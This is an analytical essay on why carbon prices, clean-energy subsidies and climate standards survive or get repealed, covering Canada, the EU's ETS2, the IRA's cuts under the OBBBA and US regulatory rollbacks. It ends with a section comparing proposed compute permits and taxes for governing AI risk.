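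In the study's experiment with short videos, one about the damage from climate change had little effect on support for policies. Another, which explained how each policy works and who would gain or lose, raised support noticeably more, including for the carbon tax. This is more encouraging than the French result, but the respondents had just watched a neutral explanation, whereas voters in an election also hear from the policies' opponents.

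In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied people who were already receiving rebates. They surveyed a Canadian panel five times, before and after the federal charge took effect in 2019, starting with about 3,000 people. They also surveyed about 1,000 people in Switzerland, which returns about two-thirds of its carbon levy on heating fuels. In both countries many people did not know that they received a rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it. Telling people the true amount raised support modestly in Switzerland but not in Canada, where it may have lowered support among Conservative voters. Party loyalty was a better predictor than the actual rebate of what Canadians thought they gained or lost.

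Part of the problem was how the rebates were paid. Swiss residents get theirs as a deduction from their health insurance premium, and Canadians at first got theirs as a line in their income tax return. Canada switched to quarterly payments in 2022, after the surveys had ended, and renamed them the Canada Carbon Rebate in 2024. By then opponents had been attacking the charge for five years. Austria began sending a "climate bonus" to all residents in September 2022, a month before it started charging for the carbon in fuels. A new government abolished the bonus in 2025 but kept the charge.

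### The spread of carbon pricing

Defenders of carbon pricing can point to how many governments have kept it. In May 2026, 87 carbon taxes and trading systems were in operation, seven more than a year earlier, according to the World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026). The average price was nearly $21 a tonne, twice that of a decade earlier, and revenue had grown from less than $30 billion in 2016 to more than $107 billion in 2025. Every large middle-income economy now has a carbon price or plans one. These figures would refute the theory if it were only that carbon prices can't pass.

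The evidence against the prediction that prices will stay low is weaker. The world emits more than 50 billion tonnes a year, so charging $21 a tonne for the 29% that carbon prices cover would raise about $300 billion. Governments collected roughly a third of that, largely because many trading systems give away most of their allowances. High carbon prices are politically possible, but so far mainly in Europe. According to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*, more than 85% of the revenue comes from Europe and Central Asia, where the average price is $68 a tonne, compared with $11 in East Asia and the Pacific and $4 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

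Washington State provides the best evidence that voters can change their minds about carbon pricing. In 2016 they rejected a carbon tax that would have started at $15 a tonne and paid for cuts in other taxes. Two years later they rejected a $15 fee that would have paid for clean energy. The legislature then passed a cap-and-trade law without a public vote, covering fuel suppliers, power stations and factories, and the market opened in 2023. In November 2024 about 62% of voters rejected an initiative to repeal the cap and forbid any replacement. Allowances were then selling for about $30, double the initial rate of either charge voters had rejected earlier, and enough to add some 27 cents to a gallon of petrol.

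The design of the law probably helped. The state spent the auction revenue on visible projects such as public transport, and the ballot included a statement that repeal would reduce funding for transport and clean air. Voters in 2018 had only been promised such spending, but by 2024 they could lose something that already existed. The cap's defenders also far outspent the repeal campaign in 2024, whereas oil companies had spent more than $30 million to defeat the 2018 fee. Allowance prices had fallen by about half from their 2023 peak before the vote, so the result doesn't show that the cap would have survived at the earlier price.

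### Industrial markets and household taxes

Washington's vote and Canada's decision to keep charging heavy industry after it stopped charging motorists suggest a way to avoid the problem the sceptics raise. A government could price emissions at factories and power stations, where few voters would see the cost, and leave households alone. Revenue figures also suggest this. According to H2 Bulletin, trading systems raised more than $80 billion in 2025, 13% more than the year before, while carbon taxes raised $27 billion, down 20%, largely because of Canada.

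In 2023, nine years after Australia repealed its carbon price, a new Labor government tightened the safeguard mechanism, which sets declining emissions limits for some 200 large industrial sites and lets them trade credits. This tradable performance standard has provoked much less of a fight than Gillard's carbon price did. California's legislature voted in 2025 to extend its cap-and-trade market to 2045.

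But Australia's first carbon price did not survive, even though it also fell on large emitters and exempted motorists. Power companies passed it on, and Abbott drew voters' attention to it in their electricity bills. Ontario's cap-and-trade system joined California's market in 2018 and lasted only until a new government took office later that year. Yet some carbon prices that households pay have lasted. Sweden has taxed household fuels for 35 years, and Switzerland still charges 120 francs a tonne on heating fuels, although voters in 2021 narrowly rejected a law that would have let the levy rise further. A carbon price on industry seems more likely to last, but it still depends on parties not fighting elections over power bills.

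Organised defenders also help a carbon price last. An industrial carbon market can create them, because companies that have invested in clean plants lose money if the price collapses. Canada's fuel charge had no comparable group of motorists who had invested because of it. Eurelectric's *In support of a predictable and meaningful Emissions Trading System* (2026), a letter that a group of business and investor organisations sent to EU leaders in October 2026, supported "a predictable, investment-oriented ETS with a meaningful carbon price". The signatories also had a direct interest in the revenue, and asked for at least half of it to go back into the sectors that pay.

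Industry has used its influence to weaken the EU market as well. In July 2026 ten governments pressed the European Commission to let companies go on polluting for up to a decade longer than the rules then allowed (Makuch, 2026, *10 EU countries demand up to extra decade of carbon pollution permits*). In their letter, they signalled that they had enough votes to block a reform they disliked. A week earlier, seven other governments, including Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden, had asked the Commission to hold firm (Makuch, 2026, *Spain, Netherlands, 5 other countries issue plea to protect ETS*). The Commission then proposed slower cuts to the cap after 2030 and free allowances for longer. Companies could also use international carbon credits from 2036 (CNA, 2026, *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry*).

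The usual threat to an industrial carbon market is a looser cap, whereas household charges have tended to end abruptly or stop rising. A loose cap can do as much harm to the climate while it lasts. But the registry, the auctions and the legal duty to hold allowances remain, so a later government can tighten the cap without rebuilding the system. The EU did this in 2018, after a decade of low prices. Canada, by contrast, would have to reintroduce a household charge that its voters remember disliking.

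### The EU's second carbon market

The EU is about to test whether cap-and-trade can last when households pay. Its second emissions trading system, ETS2, will cover fuels for road transport and heating buildings, so drivers and tenants will experience it as a fuel tax. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) explains that the system legally resembles the industrial market, except that fuel distributors will hand over the allowances.

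The EU adopted the system in 2023 and planned to start it in 2027. Member states postponed it to 2028 as part of their agreement on a 2040 climate target, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026). They feared a steep rise in energy bills for poorer households. The war with Iran has since raised fossil fuel prices, and pressure for a further delay has grown.

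At a summit in October 2026, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary (the Visegrad states) asked to delay the emissions scheme until at least 2030. Italy and Greece backed them, and Germany was among those opposed, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia seeks emissions scheme delay as EU budget divisions persist* (2026). EUalive's *European Council* lists the Nordic countries as wanting a prompt start, and Spain, France, Portugal and the Netherlands as sceptical of more delay. The leaders compromised by asking the Commission to update its assessment of the scheme's effects, particularly its design and safeguards. The Visegrad states didn't get the delay, but they also secured wording on volatile allowance prices and their effect on electricity prices, according to ta3's *Vyšehradská štvorka uspela v Bruseli* (2026).

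Both sides restated their arguments in November. Environment ministers from Denmark, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Sweden wrote to the EU's climate commissioner to reject any changes to the new carbon market, ETS2. They relied far more on the cost of importing fossil fuels than on the climate. They wrote that Europe had imported €340 billion of fossil fuels in 2025, and that higher prices since the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had added another €127 billion to the cost of imports. Ekolist.cz's *Osm zemí EU odmítá další odklad systému povolenek ETS2, ukazuje dopis* (2026) quotes them as concluding that the new market matters more than ever because it will reduce Europe's dependence on these imports. They also warned that repeated delays would deny companies the certainty they need to invest.

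The four Visegrad prime ministers drew the opposite conclusion from the same crisis. Their open letter to the Commission's president cited inflation of 3.8% in the euro area in September, energy prices 18.9% higher than a year earlier, and diesel at €2.24 a litre. They asked the Commission to let states start the system in 2030 if they wish, and to postpone the first auction of allowances, planned for January 2027. According to Domácí Politika's *Čtyři premiéři chtějí od Bruselu odklad ETS2 až do roku 2030* (2026), they complained that the Commission's last full assessment dated from 2021. They also stated the sceptics' theory, which applies to politicians like them, when they warned that people would come to see the system as a new European climate tax and turn against climate policy and the EU itself.

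Differences in national carbon prices explain much of the division. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so an allowance price of €60 a tonne would add about 16 cents, or 7% of the September price. Germany already charges €55 to €65 a tonne on transport and heating fuels and will keep that rate in 2027, so switching to the EU system at €60 would change almost nothing for its drivers. Polish drivers, who pay no such charge now, would pay the full 16 cents more. A Polish household that burns three tonnes of coal in a winter emits about seven tonnes of carbon dioxide and would pay about €420 more. Of the eight countries that signed the ministers' letter, all but Spain and the Netherlands already have a national carbon price on these fuels.

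Germany's support may therefore owe more to competition than to climate policy. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wrote to the Commission in November to reject further changes. According to Clean Energy Wire, Der Spiegel thought the likely motive was fear that German companies would keep paying a charge that rivals elsewhere avoid. Merz had said in February that the EU should be "very open" to revising or postponing its emissions trading if it harmed industry. Whatever the motive, a country that prices carbon early gains a reason to want its neighbours to do the same. This gives the policy defenders whom sceptics leave out when they argue that its losers are concentrated and its winners scattered.

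The EU has tried to reassure the rest with a price safeguard. Under rules that ministers approved in October, a price above €45 a tonne in 2020 money, a little under €60 today, can trigger the release of 40 million extra allowances instead of 20 million. One release would add about 4% to the roughly one billion allowances to be issued each year. That should dampen a spike, but it doesn't cap the price, so the Polish government can't tell voters the most they will pay. Part of the revenue will go to a Social Climate Fund for vulnerable households and small businesses, though the Canadian and Swiss surveys suggest that few recipients will connect the payments with the carbon price.

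Letting only the states that want a delay wait until 2030 might save the 2028 date, but it would create new problems. The EU would have to remove their share of allowances from the cap, or a glut would leave the other states with a very low price. Fuel would also be cheaper on one side of some borders, giving lorry drivers a reason to fill up there. In 2030, the governments that had waited would have to impose in one step a price that others had been paying for two years or, in some cases, decades.

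## Whether subsidies and standards last, and whether they prepare for a carbon price

Supporters of subsidies expected them to last longer than the carbon prices that Australia and Canada gave up, because firms that receive a subsidy have a reason to defend it. In December 2024, President Biden predicted that undoing the IRA's investments would be "politically costly and economically unsound" for the incoming administration (Olorunnipa, *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*). Less than seven months later, President Trump signed the OBBBA, which undid much of the IRA. Federal climate rules have not proved more durable.

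### How Congress cut the Inflation Reduction Act

The law's drafters had succeeded in steering investment to Republican areas. Republican districts were due to receive 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs, according to *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts with the most to gain from the manufacturing credit. All 17 backed the OBBBA, Olorunnipa reports.

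In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits, and in April four Republican senators sent a similar one. But the House passed the final bill on 3 July by 218 votes to 214, with only two Republicans against, so nearly all of the 21 voted for it. Three of the four senators also voted for it. The Senate had split 50–50 before the vice-president broke the tie, so any one of those three could have defeated the bill. The fourth, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, voted no. He had also objected to the bill's cuts to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A few days before the vote, Trump had publicly attacked Tillis, who then announced that he would not run for re-election.

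The credits' defenders won smaller concessions. Senators removed a proposed tax on wind and solar projects hours before the vote, and gave developers more time than the House had wanted. The result varied widely by technology.

| Credit | End date under the IRA | After the OBBBA |
|---|---|---|
| New, used and commercial electric vehicles | End of 2032 | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Heat pumps, insulation and rooftop solar for homes | 2032 or later | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
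| Wind and solar power | After 2032 at the earliest | Only for projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027 |
| Clean hydrogen | Construction begun by the end of 2032 | Construction begun by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | After 2032 at the earliest | Full credit for projects begun by the end of 2033, none for those begun after 2035 |
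| Manufacturing of clean energy components | End of 2032 for most products | Mostly unchanged, but ends after 2027 for wind turbine parts |
| Carbon capture | Construction begun by the end of 2032 | Same deadline, with a higher payment for carbon dioxide used to extract oil |
| Low-carbon transport fuel | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |

Congress also postponed the methane fee until 2034. The Senate's bill came close to fully repealing the IRA's support for wind and solar power but kept more of the rest, though CSIS called it essentially a full repeal of the law. The credits for consumers ended first. The surviving credits mostly benefit industries with Republican allies, such as nuclear power, oil and corn farming, so local economic interests had some influence on what Congress kept.

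Subsidies are also more vulnerable than a carbon tax to a Congress looking for savings, because repealing them frees money. Ending the credits early saved the treasury roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years, which helped pay for the bill's tax cuts.

### The electoral effects of the IRA

Republicans who wanted to keep the credits might have defied Trump if they had expected voters to punish them for giving in, but the 2024 election gave them little reason to expect that.

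*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (Miao, Finnegan and Andersson, 2026) compares counties that received private investment because of the IRA with similar counties that didn't. It uses difference-in-differences, the method researchers use to estimate the effect of carbon prices, and entropy balancing. Suppose the counties with investment gave Democrats 40% of the vote before the law passed, while other counties averaged 34%. Entropy balancing gives more weight to the more Democratic of the other counties until their average is also 40%. If the Democratic share then falls by two points in both groups, the investment has made no difference to the vote.

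Miao and colleagues found that the IRA did not consistently win or lose votes in elections for president, Congress or governor. They had considered it one of the climate policies most likely to win votes, because it promised benefits soon and imposed few direct costs. The result is disappointing for a law intended to create its own supporters, but avoiding a backlash was an achievement, since earlier studies found that voters punish governments for major climate reforms.

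The comparison can't detect an effect that was the same in every county, such as national gratitude for cheaper electric cars. People who commute to a new factory from the next county also blur the difference between the two groups. And the coalition argument relies more on corporate lobbying than on grateful voters, so election results test only part of it.

In *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, Pike (2025) also found no general effect, but estimated that investment moved the vote 2 to 3 percentage points towards the Democrats in communities under pressure from both the loss of industry and the move away from fossil fuels. Local voting data, news coverage and candidates' statements from Michigan showed the same pattern. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, looked at projects under the IRA and two other Biden laws and found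 only slight differences in the Democrats' favour. Gains this small would not worry Republicans in safe seats.

### Why the investment did not protect the law

One explanation is that the law had too little time to build support. The election came 27 months after it passed, and many of the largest projects had not started construction when Congress voted to cut the credits. By contrast, when Republicans tried and failed to repeal President Obama's health care law in 2017, people had been getting insurance through it for more than three years, and millions knew what they stood to lose. But delay does not explain why the credit for electric cars was among the first to end, since buyers could collect the money as soon as they bought a car.

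Low awareness is a second explanation. DeSmith reports that a team including the Harvard political scientist Dustin Tingley found that people who noticed new clean energy projects in their area were more likely to credit their governor than Biden. The mistake is understandable, since governors attend factory openings, while the public doesn't see companies receive the tax credit. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* also attributes the weak political response partly to people not connecting projects with federal policy. It adds that few workers organised to defend the investments, and recommends that governments inform and mobilise the people who gain from them and provide some short-term benefits.

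Some members of Congress wrote letters defending the credits and knew what their districts could lose, but still voted for the bill. Party loyalty explains their votes better than lack of time or low awareness does. The Republican strategist Doug Heye told Olorunnipa that members thought they were better off supporting the bill even if their districts lost some jobs. The other two factors probably made that choice easier, because few constituents were complaining.

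CSIS describes a case in which local interests did overcome party loyalty. In 2023 the House voted on whether to overturn Biden's pause on new tariffs on imported solar panels. Twelve of the 206 Democrats who voted broke with the president, and eight of the 217 Republicans broke with their party. Each solar factory in a Democrat's district made the member more than twice as likely to vote for tariffs. Solar developers, who wanted cheap imports, had no measurable influence.

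Breaking with the party was easier on that vote because it concerned Chinese imports, the solar industry was divided, and the fossil fuel industry had not taken a clear side. The vote was also on a separate bill, whereas Republicans who wanted to save the IRA's credits in 2025 had to block a budget that contained most of the president's agenda, which they found very hard to do. Budget reconciliation had let Democrats pass the IRA by a simple majority, and it let Republicans repeal much of it the same way.

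### American climate standards since 2025

Voters hardly notice what standards cost, which should help the standards last. But federal agencies set most American climate standards, and the leaders of those agencies change with the president.

In 2009 the EPA formally concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The agency needed this conclusion, known as the endangerment finding, to regulate emissions from new vehicles. On 12 February 2026 it rescinded the finding and eliminated every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles and engines, according to the EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

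The agency's legal argument may matter more than the repeal itself. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) defends the repeal as "the best reading" of the Clean Air Act. If the courts agree that the Act never authorised these standards, a later president could not restore them without a new act of Congress. Chemnick reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026) that environmental and health groups have challenged the repeal, partly because they believe the agency did not follow proper procedures.

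According to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, the February rule covered only new vehicles and engines, so the EPA had to address power stations separately. On 14 September it repealed the carbon standards the Biden administration had issued for them in 2024. It also proposed to remove all remaining greenhouse gas standards for power stations, arguing that the Clean Air Act does not authorise those either. States, cities and health groups have sued, and the courts had not ruled by early October (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes the legal groundwork for the agency to abandon climate regulation completely, if the courts allow it.

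Fuel-economy standards have survived in a much weaker form. A 1975 law requires the government to set them, so the administration can lower but not abolish them. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) resets the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. NHTSA, the road safety agency, signed it on 25 September. CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* reports that regulators expect new vehicles to average 34.9 miles per gallon by 2031, compared with an earlier projection of 50.4. A car driven 12,000 miles a year would use about 344 gallons at the lower figure and 238 at the higher. The OBBBA had already reduced the fine for missing the standard to zero, so manufacturers would have had little reason to meet a stricter one.

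### California's right to set its own vehicle rules

California can set stricter vehicle standards than the federal government if the EPA grants it a waiver. The state has received more than 100 waivers in five decades, and 16 other states have adopted some of its rules, as Dow notes in *Vehicle emissions fight score update* (2026). This arrangement has survived several hostile administrations, and Congress long left it alone.

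In 2025 Congress revoked the waiver for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, after Toyota, General Motors and other manufacturers lobbied for relief. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent federal regulation. The act also prevents an agency from issuing substantially the same regulation again unless Congress passes a new law, so a future Democratic president could not easily restore the waiver. California has sued, arguing that a waiver is not a regulation and that Congress could not use the act to revoke it, and the case is still pending.

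The EPA tried to repeat the manoeuvre in June 2026, when it sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009. On 2 September a federal judge, Beryl Howell, ordered the agency to restore the earlier position (Shepardson, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, 2026). Howell wrote that the EPA could not reclassify the waivers as rules when it spoke to Congress and ignore the consequences. The Senate had planned to vote that month but did not, and it has effectively run out of time under its own procedures. In November senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn the ruling (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, 2026).

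California's cap-and-trade market needs no federal waiver. In 2025, Congress cancelled the state's best-known vehicle rule, while the state legislature extended the market to 2045. The carbon price outlasted the vehicle standard mainly because different people had the power to repeal them.

### Subsidies and standards that have lasted

Other American subsidies and standards survived many changes of government. Congress repeatedly let the 1992 tax credit for wind power lapse but always renewed it, with support from Republicans in windy states such as Iowa. The lapses still did damage, because even a subsidy that lasts for decades can be too unreliable for a company planning a turbine factory. Developers rushed to finish about 13 gigawatts of wind farms in 2012, when the credit was due to expire, and built only about one gigawatt the following year.

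A federal requirement to blend biofuel into petrol has lasted since 2005, under presidents of both parties. Most of the biofuel is corn ethanol, and members of Congress of both parties from farming states defend the rule. The requirement outlasted a separate tax credit for ethanol, which expired at the end of 2011. It is a good example of a rule creating its own defenders, but they have protected it despite long-standing doubts about whether corn ethanol cuts emissions much.

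Most state requirements for renewable power have also survived. West Virginia repealed its mandate in 2015, Kansas made its targets voluntary the same year, and Ohio cut its targets in 2019, but many other states have raised theirs. A 1987 federal law forbids the Energy Department to weaken efficiency standards for household appliances once it has issued them. This makes repeal harder, but in 2025 the department still proposed to weaken or withdraw many of the standards.

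Germany's feed-in tariff guaranteed each new solar or wind plant a fixed payment by contract for 20 years, so later governments could cut the rates for new plants without breaking promises to old ones. From 2014 Germany replaced the tariff with auctions, which developers win by accepting the lowest payment. Spain made similar promises to solar investors but cut payments to existing plants after the financial crisis, and spent years defending the decision before arbitration tribunals. The OBBBA was milder than Spain's cuts because it let wind farms already receiving the ten-year production credit keep it.

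A subsidy can succeed without being permanent. China began subsidising purchases of electric cars in 2009 and ended the payments in 2022, though it kept a tax exemption and a sales mandate. Over the next three years, plug-in cars rose from just over a quarter of new car sales to about half. By then they were cheap enough to compete. American solar and wind power had reached a similar point before the OBBBA, so models project continued investment without the credits. American electric cars had not, since many still cost more than comparable petrol models.

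### Whether subsidies lead to a carbon price

A short-lived subsidy could also be worth having if it helped a government adopt a carbon price later. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, found that California and the EU both supported clean technology first and priced carbon afterwards. The early policies created companies with an interest in further emissions cuts and made those cuts cheaper.

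California began requiring its utilities to buy renewable power in 2002 and opened its carbon market in 2013. Dodyk (2024), in *Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition*, gives the European dates. The EU set targets for renewable power in 2001, passed the law for its carbon market in 2003 and in 2018 agreed the reform that raised the price. Germany had subsidised renewable power since the 1990s and was at first reluctant to join the EU market. In 2021 it introduced its own carbon price for heating and transport fuels, and it now opposes any further delay to the EU's second market.

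The order of events does not prove that the subsidies caused the carbon prices. Two years is too short for Europe's renewable power companies to have grown powerful enough to bring about the 2003 law. The 2018 reform fits the theory better, because it followed more than a decade of heavy spending on wind and solar power. But concern about climate change was rising throughout this period and could explain both the subsidies and the reform.

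Subsidies and standards do not always come before a carbon price or lead to one. Finland and Sweden introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991, before they had large programmes to support renewable power. In the United States, 29 states had adopted renewable power mandates, but only about a dozen belong to a carbon market. Texas produces more wind power than any other state and has no carbon price. A wind company that already earns good profits from subsidies may see little reason to lobby for a carbon tax. Dodyk counts Canada as a success for the sequence because its national carbon price of 2018 came after years of ineffective subsidies and rules. But the government removed the charge on consumers the year after Dodyk wrote.

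Meckling and colleagues accept that starting with subsidies is risky. Firms may profit by collecting more support than they need, and the early policy may lock in an inferior technology, as the biofuel requirement arguably has. In Europe, subsidies also contributed to the long slump in permit prices, so for several years they weakened the carbon pricing they were supposed to prepare for.

### When a subsidy can change a majority

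Dodyk works out when this strategy should succeed, using a model with two periods and a legislature in which each member represents one district. Some districts use polluting equipment and can pay to replace it with clean equipment, though clean equipment suits some of them better than others. If polluting districts hold a majority, they block a carbon tax high enough to match the damage from emissions. A government that cares about the climate can instead subsidize districts that convert.

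Suppose a district's firms earn $50 million in each of two periods with their old equipment. Clean equipment costs $20 million to install in the first period and would earn $30 million in the second. Leaving aside the carbon tax and what the government does with the revenue, the firms make $100 million if they keep the old equipment and $60 million if they convert, so a subsidy of just over $40 million persuades them to convert. A carbon tax then costs them nothing, and their representative can vote for it. If the clean equipment would earn $45 million instead of $30 million, a subsidy of just over $25 million is enough.

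The government has to persuade the median legislator to get a majority. It also has to keep the votes of districts that are already clean, which like receiving carbon tax revenue but oppose higher taxes to subsidise others, so carbon tax revenue from the two periods has to cover the subsidies. The strategy works only if clean technology is productive enough and conversion is cheap enough. It can also fail if the government cares so much about emissions that firms expect a very high carbon tax in the second period. More firms then convert, and the subsidy bill becomes too large for the clean districts to accept.

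Dodyk finds that if the government is likely to lose power, firms doubt that a high carbon tax will follow, so fewer convert and claim the subsidy. This makes the programme cheaper and can make it easier to pass. Dodyk suggests that the IRA's passage in a deeply divided country makes the result plausible. But the mechanism fits the IRA less well, because the law's cost kept rising as companies claimed more than forecasters had expected.

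A more basic problem is that legislators in the model vote according to their districts' economic interests, and many Republicans did not when they voted on the OBBBA in 2025. Supporters of the theory can reasonably reply that the districts had not yet converted, because most of the factories were unfinished. But this means a government using the strategy has to hold power, or at least prevent repeal, for as long as its projects take to build.

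### What it costs to wait

If subsidies come first, a government still has to decide when to start charging for carbon. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026, published online December 2025) estimated what is lost by waiting. Jonas Meckling is a co-author, as is Jessica Green, whose review found that carbon pricing had cut emissions only slightly.

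The researchers used GCAM-USA, a model of the American energy system that covers all 50 states to 2050. Clark lists the main scenarios in *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy*: subsidies alone, a carbon price alone, subsidies followed by a carbon price after 10 or 20 years, and subsidies that stop and start. To compare the cost of different delays, the researchers estimated the 2050 carbon price needed for total emissions over the whole period to match those under a carbon price from the start. That reference case cut emissions by 80% by 2050.

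The table gives the results Peng reports in *What About Emissions?*, and the last column shows what they would mean if the reference case needed a price of $200 a tonne in 2050, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Policy | Carbon price needed in 2050 | If the reference price is $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price from the start | Reference case | $200 |
| Steady subsidies, carbon price within 10 years | 11% higher | $222 |
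| Steady subsidies, carbon price after 20 years | Up to 40% higher | Up to $280 |
| Stop-start subsidies and a late carbon price | 67% higher | $334 |

Waiting raises the later carbon price because emissions add up, and whatever a country fails to cut early, it has to cut later on top of the cuts it already needed. In the model, steady subsidies cut American energy emissions by 32% between 2015 and 2030, though each additional dollar cut emissions by less as the technologies matured. Stop-start subsidies cut them by only 24%. In the scenario with a 20-year wait, the country also relies much more on machines or forests to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which nobody has yet done on the necessary scale.

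An increase of 11% is worth accepting if ten years of subsidies make a carbon price noticeably more likely. But Luo and colleagues also found that subsidies did not reduce the carbon price that the country eventually needed, although some supporters had hoped that cheap clean technology would make a high price unnecessary. In the model, subsidies made clean energy cheaper and expanded its use, but left much more oil and gas in use than a carbon price did, because they did not make fossil fuels more expensive. The economic result is therefore slightly against starting with subsidies, so the case for doing so has to rest on politics.

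The model leaves out politics. In every delayed scenario, the carbon price starts on schedule, whether or not subsidies have won any support for it. Peng notes that fossil fuel companies that survive a long subsidy phase could resist a steep price more strongly. The study tests subsidies and a carbon price only in sequence, although many governments use both at once. It gives no separate estimate for standards, because its carbon price represents every policy that forces fossil fuels out. It also does not count jobs, energy security or stronger domestic supply chains, which are among the main reasons governments choose industrial policy.

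Peng sees the IRA as an incomplete sequence and warns against treating its repeal as proof that industrial policy fails. On this view, governments should make subsidies durable and plan for the carbon price from the start. That advice follows from the model, but the IRA's drafters did try to make the law durable, and Peng does not show how they could have succeeded when the opposing party could repeal it by a simple majority.

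Since the repeal, supporters of subsidies have continued to argue that subsidies should come before a carbon price. In December 2025 the Roosevelt Institute argued that American growth depends on carbon-intensive consumption, so the government should first invest in clean alternatives for consumers to prevent a backlash against a carbon price. Monika Schnitzer and Gernot Wagner make a similar case in an article on Columbia Business School's website. They put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide well above $200. A carbon price at that level would add almost $2 to a gallon of petrol, which few drivers would accept without an affordable alternative. But consumers did little to save the credits for electric cars and home improvements, which fitted this plan best.

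The United States has little time left to switch to a carbon price within ten years of the IRA. It would need a national price by 2032, and the next president takes office in January 2029. A later start would put the country closer to the stop-start scenario, and Congress would have to pass a higher price after fewer years of subsidised investment.

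## Taxes, permits, liability and rules proposed for AI risk

Most instruments that governments could use against AI risk exist only as proposals. So far governments have relied mainly on rules, as in the European Union, and on voluntary commitments, as in the United States. The gravest concern is a catastrophe, which could happen if people lost control of an AI system or somebody used one to make a biological weapon. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, treat this risk as an externality, because a company that builds a more powerful model keeps the profit while everyone else, including future generations, shares the danger.

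### Tradable permits for computing power

Companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), Christoph proposes a version of cap-and-trade for the computing power these chips provide, known as compute. Cloud companies already meter compute and bill for it by the hour, so a regulator could verify how much a company uses much more easily than it could judge how dangerous a model is.

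The regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute and other signs of a model's likely abilities. It would then cap the total compute for those runs over some period and issue permits up to the cap. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and set a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits a run requires. Developers could trade permits, and the regulator would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties.

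In an invented example, the regulator auctions 200 permits, and labs A and B buy 100 each. Both plan a training run of 100 units of compute. Lab A has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits. Lab B has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150. If B buys A's 20 spare permits, its 120 permits cover only 80 units of compute. They would cover the whole run if B improved its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1.2. At $2 million a permit, each 0.1 cut in the multiplier reduces the permits B needs for the run by 10, which are worth $20 million.

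That incentive is the best argument for the scheme. Developers now decide for themselves how much to spend on safety, and permits would make some of that spending pay for itself. The regulator also wouldn't have to prescribe safety methods that might soon become outdated. Christoph would use auction revenue to pay for auditors and evaluators in countries that lack them.

With the multiplier, however, the cap no longer fixes the total amount of compute. The same 200 permits would allow 250 units if every developer scored 0.8, but only about 133 if every developer scored 1.5. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the evaluators, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby them. Penalties would also have to be large. If a lab could save $40 million by hiding part of a run and had a one-in-ten chance of being audited, only a fine above $400 million would deter it.

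The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their training runs to stay below the threshold. They could also learn to build more capable models with less compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. A cap would give every developer the same incentive, so the regulator might have to keep lowering it to stop models from becoming more capable.

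Christoph replies that permits would work alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses. Bank regulators face similar problems when they require more capital against riskier assets, but they still require it. The reply is reasonable for dangers that grow with the size of a training run, but permits would do little about a dangerous model that somebody can train cheaply.

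Bornstein and Bedi propose their own cap-and-trade system to make AI more efficient. It would reduce the computation that companies use to run their models, which would lower emissions and let universities and small companies profit from being efficient. They hope that spreading AI development more widely would also make it safer, but they did not design the system to prevent a catastrophe. It would reward developers for efficiency even if they were reckless, and a careful developer with an inefficient model would still have to pay.

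### What an AI tax could charge for

Faivre and Cen give three purposes for a tax on AI. It could discourage harmful activity, compensate the people who bear the costs, or pay for the officials who oversee the industry. The purpose affects what the government should tax, and each option leaves companies a way to avoid paying.

| What the government taxes | What the tax covers | How a company could avoid it |
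|---|---|---|
| Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes | Customers' use of models, but not the training of new ones | Run its own models instead of buying access |
| Purchases of data-centre computing | Both training and use | Build its own data centre |
| Electricity and water at data centres | All computing there, including work unrelated to AI | Move the computing to another state or country |
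| Profits above a set level | The companies that gain most from AI | Report the profits in a country with lower taxes |

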